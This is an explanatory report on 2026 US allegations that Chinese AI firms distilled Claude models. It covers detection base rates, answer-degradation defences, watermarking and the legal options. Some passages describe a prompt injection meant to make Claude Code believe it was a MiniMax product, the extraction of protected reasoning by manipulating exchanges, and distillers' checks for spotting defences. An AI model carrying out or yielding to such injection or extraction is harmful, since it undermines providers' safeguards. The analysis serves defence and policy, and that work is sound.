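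The evidence of monitoring is weaker. Anthropic announces its models publicly and wants customers to try them, and many honest businesses switch on the first day. If the February count included traffic from the reseller MiniMax secretly owned, some of the shift came from customers who chose the new model themselves rather than from a decision by MiniMax.

Anthropic does not explain why more than half the traffic stayed on older models. MiniMax may have wanted to finish datasets it had already begun, or may have found a cheaper model good enough for some tasks. Some of its sellers may not have offered the new model yet.

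### Claude Code as a tool and as a teacher

The NSA, CISA and FBI complain that MiniMax used Claude Code on its internal software, but that is ordinary work. If an engineer asks Claude Code to speed up a program that loads training data, MiniMax is not training a model on Claude's output, even if it later uses the program to train M2.

MiniMax could also use the same session for distillation by saving it and training a model on it. A record of which files Claude read, what it changed and how it tested the result is a good training example of agentic coding, one of the abilities Anthropic says MiniMax wanted. The agencies do not say whether MiniMax kept its engineers' sessions.

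The agencies also accuse MiniMax of using prompt injection, or planted instructions, to try to make Claude Code believe it was a MiniMax product. Prompt injection usually harms another user, as when a hidden line on a web page tells an assistant to forward its owner's emails. The term is a little odd here because MiniMax was itself the user. Claude Code comes with built-in instructions about what it is, and the agencies may mean that MiniMax inserted text to override those instructions.

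Renaming a model takes little skill and can be innocent. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude will often give it the company's own name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in all ten runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a one-line instruction that it was Kimi. If MiniMax only wanted to keep Claude's name out of its training data, it could have replaced the name afterwards with a text editor. The injection is therefore consistent with distillation but poor evidence of it.

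### Thirty-seven days between Fable 5 and K3

The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they do not say how much. The release dates limit what Moonshot could have done with the data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |
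| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios, of the White House, accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 8 September | The agencies repeat the accusation |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the first date, and CSET gives K3's. The interruption in June followed an export-control order that covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check who was a foreign national, so it took Fable offline for everyone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Fable was therefore generally available for about 18 of the 37 days before K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July.

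The day after Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked about the timing on X: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian counted from 1 July, when Fable came back, and left out the three days in June. Those days matter because Moonshot could have spent the next five weeks filtering answers collected by 12 June and training on them. If it had relied on answers collected in July, it would have had to collect, filter and train in about two weeks.

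Large models are also trained in stages, and only some of those stages would have happened too early to use Fable data. Moonshot's schedule is not public, so the durations in the table are rough figures for models of this kind.

| Stage | Usual duration | Possible use of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on trillions of tokens of general text | Months | Almost none, because most of this stage must have been over by 9 June |
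| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | Days to weeks | A source of examples, most easily ones collected in June |
| Reinforcement learning on scored attempts | Weeks | A grader or a writer of practice tasks, probably in the later part |
| Final corrections | Days | A source of examples for particular weaknesses |

NVIDIA says K3 went through supervised fine-tuning, and its page on the model lists the sources of the training data as undisclosed. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, called worries about distillation largely overblown, partly because distillation takes up only a small part of training. That is a good reason not to credit Fable with most of K3's ability, but it also weakens Xian's reply, because such a short step can fit into a few weeks.

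A small share of Moonshot's traffic to Fable could have been enough. Anthropic's September count for the company averaged 250,000 exchanges a day. If one percent of those had gone to Fable on each of the 18 days, Moonshot would have collected 45,000 exchanges. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 examples were enough for a large gain. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published the real share.

Some requests for Fable would also have produced answers from a different model. Anthropic launched Fable with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests. When they flag a request as suspected distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic tells the user about the switch, so a careful distiller could discard those answers, but a customer of a transfer station might never see the notice. Some of what the agencies call Fable 5 data could therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

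### What Kratsios alleged, and on what evidence

Kratsios made a broader accusation than the agencies later did. In a post quoted by CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, he wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation and could switch quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had trained its models on GB300 servers, which contain advanced Nvidia chips, and that it had either newly acquired the servers or used them through Thailand. The chips may matter for export controls, but they are not evidence of where K3's training data came from.

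The internal platform sounds like the central routing system in the advisory. If they are the same system, Moonshot may be one of the companies that part of the advisory describes. Kratsios did not explain how the government learned of the platform or the Fable data, and the agencies gave no source in September either.

Anthropic's records could help show whether Moonshot obtained Fable's answers. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, and then deletes it in almost all cases. When Kratsios posted on 22 July, Anthropic should still have had every request from July. But the last requests from June, which Moonshot would have had the most time to use, had been due for deletion ten days earlier. Anthropic may have kept them if it was already investigating, but it has not published any finding that Moonshot did so.

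Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. In a sarcastic post, one employee, Xian, mocked the idea of training a whole model on Fable but did not say whether Moonshot had used any of Fable's output. The outside experts Shen cites complained that the officials had given no justification, and some argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's output. That could be true even if Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale.

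Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, offers another explanation for K3's strength. It says that design changes and "refined training and data recipes" made the 2.8-trillion-parameter model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 still trails Fable 5 overall. Real design advances don't rule out distillation, however, and the phrase "data recipes" is broad enough to include it.

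### Tests of whether K3 resembles Claude

K3's accusers had some evidence to cite soon after its release. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that on 17 July, K3 answered "Claude" four of the ten times it was asked who it was, with no other instructions. In a repeat of the test on 20 July, it answered "Kimi" every time, which suggests that Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

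They also summarize a parallel study by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who found the same confusion. The Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. Most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one wording of the question, so the rate depends heavily on how the question is asked. In some tests K3 also gave dated technical names for Claude models, which the real models do not give for themselves. The example the researchers quote belongs to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it points to older Claude material and is not evidence about Fable.

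K3's style gives a different picture. The LessWrong researchers counted verbal habits in answers to scenarios that tempted a model to lie.

| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| The word "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

On two of the three habits, K3 is much closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude. The researchers picked the habits by hand and call this part of their work exploratory. K3 was as honest as Claude in these scenarios, but so was GPT-5.2. Greenblatt's results were also mixed. K3 talked about its values much as Claude does, but it reasoned more like OpenAI's models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which K3 continued a short piece of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. K3's answers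 then shifted towards Claude's style and in some cases almost matched Claude's own answers, but language models often imitate the text they are asked to continue.

Even a close match would not show how Claude's text reached K3. People post Claude's answers on forums, publish articles written with it and upload whole programming sessions. The same paper reports finding 6,708 public sessions with Claude, GPT and Gemini models on GitHub and Hugging Face alone. The technical names of Claude models also appear in public code, because a program has to specify which model to use. A company that collects web pages for pretraining will pick up such material without opening any false accounts.

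The comparison models in Greenblatt's study count somewhat against this explanation, since they were presumably trained on web text too and never called themselves Claude. But an older model would have had less of Claude's writing in its training data, and a developer can train a model to give the right name. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 also makes this kind of mistake, sometimes claiming to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek.

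That post also reports an experiment in which researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teacher models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They removed every example that mentioned a model or a laboratory, then trained open models on the rest. Many of the student models still began calling themselves GPT or Claude. So a distiller that deletes Claude's name from its training data may still end up with a model that calls itself Claude, but so might a company that trained on enough Claude text from the web.

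A model can also pick up Claude's habits from another model's outputs. MarketWatch reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. If K2.5 had learned some of its style from Claude, Inkling could sound like Claude even if its developer never queried Claude.

Tests of K3's abilities have also not settled whether it was trained on Fable's output. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, measured K3's hacking skills, not the origin of its training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse than the leading American models. Fable routes most hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so a model trained on Fable's output would learn little about hacking. But a model that was never trained on Fable's output might be weak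 at hacking too.

None of these researchers compared K3 with Fable 5 itself. A more telling test would compare the released K3 with a copy saved before 9 June, though probably only Moonshot has one. If K3 had suddenly become more like Fable 5 after that date, old web pages could not explain the change.

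## Detecting the traffic, altering the answers and testing for alteration

Nobody can test a model such as Kimi K3 for traces of Claude until its developer has trained it on whatever answers the developer collected. The agencies want American providers to act earlier, by spotting distillers among their customers and giving them answers that make poor training data. They also say that Chinese companies check the answers they collect for signs of alteration.

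### The warning signs

The agencies' main warning signs concern how customers use their accounts, and honest customers can produce every one of them.

| Warning sign | Why a distiller might show it | An honest customer who looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| One account used from many network addresses and programs | A whole team shares the account | A consulting firm whose staff share a login and work from clients' offices |
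| Use around the clock | Software sends the prompts | An airline with a customer-service chatbot |
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | Several people use up one plan's allowance | A programmer who runs several coding agents in parallel |
| A new account at its maximum at once | It replaces a banned account, and the work was already waiting | A company that has just left a competitor and brought its software along |
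| Traffic on the scale of a large business | A bulk collection job is running | A doctoral student running a big benchmark over a weekend |

Paganini lists all of these except the business-scale traffic, which NSA, CISA and FBI mention in their executive summary. CyberInsider describes that sign as enterprise-scale traffic on consumer subscriptions, which is more suspicious than heavy traffic alone because a large business would normally have a business contract. Paganini notes that any one sign may mean nothing and that the agencies are relying on combinations. eSecurity Planet warns that heavy business use can look much like distillation.

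The prompts are better clues. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt telling a model to act as an expert data analyst. Such a prompt seems harmless on its own and looks suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An insurer that uses one template for every claim also sends many similar prompts, but they would normally come from its own accounts and concern real claims.

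### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and distillers hold 1,000 of them. The provider's detector catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so fewer than 9 percent of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. The detector is fairly accurate, but honest customers outnumber distillers 999 to 1, so even a 1 percent error rate produces thousands of false flags.

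The provider can do better by requiring a second sign before it flags an account. The table shows the result if the second sign is exactly as accurate as the first. In the last row, the second sign is instead a match with another provider's records, such as a payment card used for banned accounts. The assumption there is that half of the distillers who show the first sign also match, but only one in a thousand of the honest customers who show it do.

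| What the provider requires | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two signs with unrelated errors | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Two signs that half of the wrongly flagged customers share | 903 | 4,995 | 15% |
| One sign and a match at another provider | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The signs on the agencies' list will often occur together, as in the third row. Anyone who leaves coding agents running overnight will both use the model around the clock and use up their allowance, so the second sign adds little evidence to the first. A shared payment card adds more because it doesn't depend on how much a customer uses the model.

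Requiring a match at another provider makes the flags much more reliable, but it misses more than half of the distillers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the provider does with flagged customers. It can tolerate many wrong flags if it only asks these customers to verify their identity, but it needs to be much surer before it bans them or secretly gives them worse answers.

Distillers' accounts also come in groups, so an investigator can sometimes make one decision about hundreds of them. If 300 accounts share a card and send similar prompts, the investigator can combine the evidence from all of them. But a transfer station's accounts would share the same features, so the evidence might show only that the accounts belong to a reseller.

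### What response alteration would look like

SecureWorld reports that the agencies suggest making the reasoning shallower, reaching the answer by a different correct route, or varying the style. A provider could also pass the request to a weaker model, and could vary these changes between requests so the suspect has no fixed pattern to recognize. The table shows how each change might affect the answer to a question about how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5.

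| Treatment | Response |
|---|---|
| None | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5. That counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |
| Shallower reasoning | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. |
| Different correct reasoning | Every run of 15 numbers contains 7. Six runs reach 90 and give 42. Then 93, 95, 96, 99 and 100 make 47. |
| Changed style | Forty-seven! Count the threes and the fives, then take off the six you counted twice. |
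| Weaker model | 33 + 20 = 53. |

Only the weaker model gets the answer wrong, so the other changes would do little harm to an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspected. They might not do much harm to a distiller either, because training on several correct routes to the same answer can even help. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba added varied correct solutions to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 49.3 percent, compared with 35.9 percent when trained only on the original solutions.

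There is better evidence for making the reasoning shallower. In the experiment with web agents described earlier, students trained on reasoning that broke off partway did worse than students trained on no reasoning. However, an honest customer would notice an explanation that stops mid-sentence. A short but complete explanation is harder to notice, but it would probably also harm a student less.

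The agencies advise providers not to tell suspects about the change because, as SecureWorld explains, a distiller who knew about it could work around it. Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude Fable 5 users when it switches them to a weaker model.

### Experiments on answers that resist distillation

A provider would ideally write answers that are as useful as ever to a reader but nearly useless for training. Savani and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method uses a small stand-in for the distiller's student model to estimate how much harm each possible next token would do to the student's training. It then makes the harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form, the new probability of a token t is

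p′(t) ∝ p(t) × exp(λ · h(t))

where p(t) is the teacher's ordinary probability, h(t) is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and their harm scores are 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1, the harmful token's probability rises only to 0.42. With λ at 1, it rises to 0.64, and the teacher now usually picks the token it considers second best.

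The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to stand in for the student. The actual student was a Llama model of similar size, since a provider can't know which model its opponent is training. On two sets of mathematics problems, the student learned less from the altered answers than from ordinary answers of the same accuracy. But increasing λ also made the teacher's answers worse, so the provider still had to balance protecting its model against giving customers good answers.

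Rewriting a trace while keeping its information harms the customer less, but it gave only modest protection in the experiment described earlier. Inserting wrong details may be an even poorer defence. Snorkel AI (2025) summarizes a study by Li and colleagues, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, which found that the structure of a long chain of thought mattered more to students than whether its details were correct. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 traces and then damaged the traces in different ways. Changing half of the numbers at random lowered the student's score on the 2024 mathematics competition described earlier by 3.3 percentage points, or one of its 30 problems, while shuffling two thirds of the reasoning steps lowered it by 13.3 points, or four problems. The smaller loss could easily be due to chance, but it is strikingly small given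 how many numbers were wrong.

*Style over Substance* (2025) also found that student models could gain from the style of reasoning traces, such as stopping to check, even when some of the traces led to wrong answers. These results are a problem for a provider that alters its answers, because a distiller can do without many of the details that an honest customer needs to be right.

Both studies suggest that a defence should target the structure of the reasoning trace. In a long trace, sentences that set out the next step or cast doubt on the last one seem to guide the student model more than the arithmetic does. Altering only those sentences also leaves most of the text unchanged, so the change is harder to detect than one spread over the whole trace.

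An altered answer can also carry a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that lets the provider recognize the text later. At each step, the provider uses a secret rule to divide the possible next tokens into two groups and slightly favours one. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues trained student models on watermarked text and found the same preference in the models' output. They could detect it with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark.

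Watermarking could help supply evidence that is missing from the case against the six companies. Tests of K3 can't show whether it learned Claude's habits from false accounts or from ordinary web pages. If Anthropic put a particular watermark only into answers for suspected accounts, web pages would be a much less likely source of any trace of it in a model. Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, which would make testing for the watermark easier. A distiller could weaken the watermark by having another model reword the answers, though this adds cost and may make the answers worse.

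### Differential privacy

Adding random noise is another way of altering answers, and differential privacy is the best-developed theory of how much to add. It limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a system's outputs. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of outputs S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

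A small ε means that the outputs would be almost equally likely with or without that person's record.

For a yes-or-no question, the procedure can give the wrong answer some of the time. It may answer correctly 95 percent of the time with ε at 3, but only 73 percent of the time with ε at 1. A provider that applied the procedure to a model's answers with ε at 1 would mislead its honest customers on more than a quarter of such questions. A distiller could ask three versions of each question and take the majority answer, which would be right 82 percent of the time if the errors were independent.

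The theory's simple rule for repeated questions is to add up their ε values. To keep the total at 1 over a million questions, the provider would have to set ε at one millionth for each, which would make the answers no better than coin tosses. More refined accounting allows a larger ε, but not nearly large enough to make the answers useful.

Differential privacy is also poorly suited to preventing distillation, because it hides individual records, whereas a distiller wants general abilities, which show in nearly every good answer. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues even used distillation to make a private model. They trained 250 teacher models on separate portions of a collection of handwritten digits and had them vote on which digit each new image showed. They added noise to the votes to protect the individual records, then used 100 of the resulting labels, along with unlabelled images, to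 train a student. The student still recognized 98.0 percent of digits correctly, compared with 99.2 percent for a model trained without privacy.

### How distillers check what they receive

The agencies accuse the companies of using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". In general terms, this means a company measures the quality of the answers it collects and treats an unexpected drop as a sign that the provider has changed them. It can then discard the answers or move to another route, using the failover described earlier.

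Testing by distillers limits how much a provider can alter its answers. A large drop in quality hurts the student model more but is easier to notice. A small drop may go undetected, but experiments suggest that students can tolerate a good deal of damage. Alteration works best if the provider can find changes that harm training without affecting the qualities a distiller measures, which is roughly the aim of *Antidistillation Sampling*.

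The checks are weak evidence of intent. Any developer who trains on another model's answers has to filter out the bad ones, and would build much the same system if it owned that model. Companies that buy access through transfer stations have another reason to check answers, because some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model. When the quality falls, the company may not know whether the provider or the reseller is responsible. To show that the companies built their checks to defeat American defences, the agencies would need evidence such as design documents or internal messages, and they cite none.

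### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

Providers can instead try to stop distillers from obtaining the most valuable material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning that began no later than the first week of July. The operators extracted the reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases, so securing the stored data would not have been enough.

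Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), quotes the company as saying that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction expressed as a ratio. The reduction appears to come from restricting access to Claude's reasoning, so it is little evidence of whether secretly altering answers would work.

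Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the distillation it detects, so a campaign that changed its methods and escaped notice would look like a success for the defence. The distillation that remains could also be considerable, since even one percent of the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September would be 1.9 million, far more than the s1 experiment needed. Still, if the reduction is real, distillers would have much less material to choose from.

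### When the suspect is innocent

The Next Web objects that the agencies are advising companies to quietly degrade service for people without proof that they have done anything wrong. Every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers and no way to know that they are worse. SecureWorld adds that now the advice is public, honest heavy users may reasonably wonder whether their own answers are being degraded.

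*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies advise altering answers only in high-confidence cases. The agencies also say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes instead of silently degrading their answers.

The agencies' executive summary is looser and recommends altered answers for "suspected malicious distillation attempts". The difference matters in the example with a million accounts, where a provider that acted on one sign would secretly alter the answers of 9,990 honest customers. If it required two signs with unrelated errors, it would still affect 100 honest customers. Under the same two-sign rule and error rates, a provider with 50 million accounts would affect 5,000.

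Secrecy also makes the mistakes hard to correct. If the provider wrongly closes a customer's account, the customer will complain, and the provider can review the case and improve its detector. But a customer who gets a shallow answer will probably blame the model, so the provider may never learn how often it is wrong and could go on trusting detections that it wrongly rates as high-confidence.

The exception for researchers works only if the provider knows who they are. Evaluators who want to see what ordinary customers get have good reason not to announce their tests. Many academics also access the models through resellers. If a provider altered the answers sent to those accounts, the academics could publish measurements that don't reflect what most customers get.

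A customer who pays for Claude Opus but secretly receives a weaker model hasn't received what the provider advertised, which could count as deception under American consumer law. Changing an answer's style, or giving different but correct reasoning, would be easier to defend. A provider could reduce the risk by reserving the right to alter answers in its terms of use, and by using open measures such as identity checks when the evidence against a customer is not nearly certain.

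### Sharing what each provider sees

In the earlier example, a match at another provider can be found only if providers share information. Anthropic said in February that it was already giving technical indicators to other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It also published its September 2026 threat report partly to help other developers recognize similar activity on their platforms.

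The agencies want this sharing to become routine and to include aggregators. SecureWorld points out that they do not say who should organize it or what legal protection participants would need, and that competing laboratories have no established mechanism for sharing on this scale. The laboratories do have the beginnings of such a mechanism in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share information about distillation, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they exchanged.

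American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing the details of a stolen payment card is unlikely to break it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. An agreement about whom to refuse is riskier, because DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a joint decision by several companies not to supply a rival can be an illegal boycott. The American companies are safer if each receives the information and then decides for itself whom to refuse.

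The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, but it does not permit boycotts or the sharing of customer lists. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys or false identities goes well beyond that. It is less clear that the act would cover sharing information about a company that pays for an ordinary subscription in its own name and trains a model on the answers. Congress also let the act lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before extending it, which made it an uncertain basis for a permanent arrangement.

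A broader definition could settle some of these doubts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counts getting around a provider's contractual or geographic controls as unauthorized access. If Congress adopted a similar definition for information sharing, providers would not have to show that a customer had also used a stolen key or a false name. But the definition would also cover the programmer in Hangzhou who uses a transfer station to fix a bug. Providers would need a rule for how long to keep such a person on a shared list and a way for people to get their names removed. Otherwise, a person could lose access to several companies' services because of one company's mistake.

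Sharing prompts may also expose private information about people who have nothing to do with distillation. Companies can avoid much of this risk by sharing a coded fingerprint of a repeated instruction instead of its text. But an exact fingerprint no longer matches if the sender changes a word, so companies would also need to compare timing, payment details and network addresses.

The White House memorandum of April 2026 committed the government to helping companies coordinate better against distillation, according to Security Management, which asked the White House for more details and got no reply. Since the advisory, the visible progress has come mainly from the companies' own disclosures, including OpenAI's in September and Anthropic's in October. These show other providers what to look for, but they appear weeks or months after the activity began, and a distiller can change accounts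 in a day.

Even fast sharing would leave enforcement to the government, since a provider can close an account but can't punish a company in Beijing. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from another American think tank, argues that private companies probably can't close this gap alone. It recommends that the government consider adding the distillers to the Entity List, which would restrict exports to them, and imposing sanctions on them and those who help them.

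## Whether the conduct was malicious, central to Chinese AI and known to Beijing

Treating the six companies as a group, the agencies judge that their distillation was malicious, that it is the core of their AI development, and that the Chinese government likely knew about it. Any of these judgments could be wrong even if the agencies have described every tactic correctly.

### Where accepted distillation ends

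In the executive summary, NSA, CISA and FBI write that the companies broke the providers' terms of use, got around limits on where the models are sold, hid who was querying them, and did all this on an industrial scale, but the agencies do not define "malicious" distillation there.

The first three complaints concern permission. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, calls authorization "the key distinction". American developers make much the same distinction. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* accepts that developers may authorize distillation to make smaller versions of their models or adapt them to fields such as the life sciences. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that academics commonly distil commercial models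 for research. Most people in the field accept this if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Toner leads CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

The table applies these tests to some examples.

| Case | Does the model's owner allow it? | Does the user hide their identity? | Does it train a competing model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google trains Gemini Flash on a larger Gemini | Yes | No | No |
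| Thinking Machines fine-tunes Inkling on answers from Kimi K2.5 | Yes, under an open licence | No | Yes |
| A university trains a small model on GPT's answers for a paper | Usually tolerated | No | No |
| A programmer in Hangzhou fixes a bug through a transfer station | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba trains Qwen on Claude's answers, as alleged | No | Yes | Yes |

A large volume of requests makes an innocent explanation less likely and increases the provider's loss, but it doesn't make permitted use forbidden. A bank can send Claude millions of requests with Anthropic's permission, while a student who trains a rival chatbot on a few thousand answers may break the terms.

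"Malicious" also suggests a wish to do harm, but the agencies describe companies that wanted better models for less money. In cybersecurity, people often use the word for any deliberate unauthorized activity, whatever the motive. If the agencies' account is right, the conduct was malicious in that sense.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that model companies use worldwide, including in the United States. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

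Much of this answers a charge the agencies did not make, since they accept distillation as a technique. The statement, as reported by Xinhua, does not mention false accounts or transfer stations. The spokesperson also pointed out that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) traces this argument to July, when the ministry said many American companies had done so. But developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models under licences that let others train on the output. An American company needs no false account to distil these models, so the comparison fits rather well with the agencies' distinction between distillation itself and the use of false accounts to carry it out.

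The double-standard charge applies more strongly to how some Americans define the offence. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) limits the term to distillation for a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that opened a thousand false accounts to copy Claude would break the same terms of use but fall outside that definition.

The foreign ministry responded more mildly. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She credited China's AI progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and called on the two countries to work together.

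American developers can also be accused of hypocrisy. Authors, artists and news organisations have sued them for training on copyrighted work without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. This is an even closer parallel, because Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of much the same thing. After Anthropic's February disclosures, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Musk runs a competitor, xAI, whose Grok models are on the agencies' lists.

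Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* replies that the two kinds of conduct differ, because the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and because American courts can hold American developers accountable. It also argues that the government has a security interest whether or not those developers behaved well. Given what Reddit alleges, the second argument is stronger. The American developers' past conduct does not give the six companies permission to use Claude, but it does make it harder for the developers to present themselves simply as victims.

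### What American law covers

Contract law fits the conduct most easily. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the distillation they detected breached their terms. A provider can close an account on that ground without going to court. Winning damages is harder, because the provider has to show that the company behind the distillation accepted the terms. If a transfer station opened the account and the company only paid the station, the company may never have seen the terms. Even if the provider won, it would probably have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

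Copyright offers less, because a work whose only author is a machine gets no American copyright, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025. Providers' standard terms also give customers whatever rights the provider has in the output, though Anthropic does this only if customers obey the terms. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) summarizes an article by the legal scholar Han Shuo that raises a more basic objection. Han argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, whereas distillation takes what a model can do.

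Han considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable. Still, he proposes that Beijing create compulsory licences that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. Such a scheme would make little sense if Chinese developers were already clearly free to distil those models.

A trade-secret claim depends on what the distiller took. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a secret by improper means. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a program had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that taking so many might still be improper because together they could reveal a secret database. A provider could cite this precedent to make the same argument about millions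 of Claude's answers.

The comparison is imperfect because insurance quotes come straight out of a database, while a student model trained on Claude's answers ends up with different weights and may behave differently. American law also allows people to reverse engineer a product they obtained lawfully. The hidden chain of thought is more likely to qualify as a secret than the answers are, since providers withhold it from everyone. Just Security calls the status of extracted outputs a novel question.

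The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better where someone used false credentials. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a person who is allowed into a system doesn't violate the act merely by misusing what they find there. A paying subscriber who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably doesn't violate it. Someone who uses a stolen API key is in a much weaker position, and so is someone who comes back after a ban. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses.

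Some of the conduct falls outside these laws. SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, so it did not need an account or have to access Anthropic's computers. Just Security points out that even with a clear violation, prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants from China to trial.

### What Washington has proposed and done

Export controls and sanctions avoid many of these problems because the government can impose them without a trial. The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause" to believe that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the executives and proxy operators involved, and blocking the companies altogether only if they continue.

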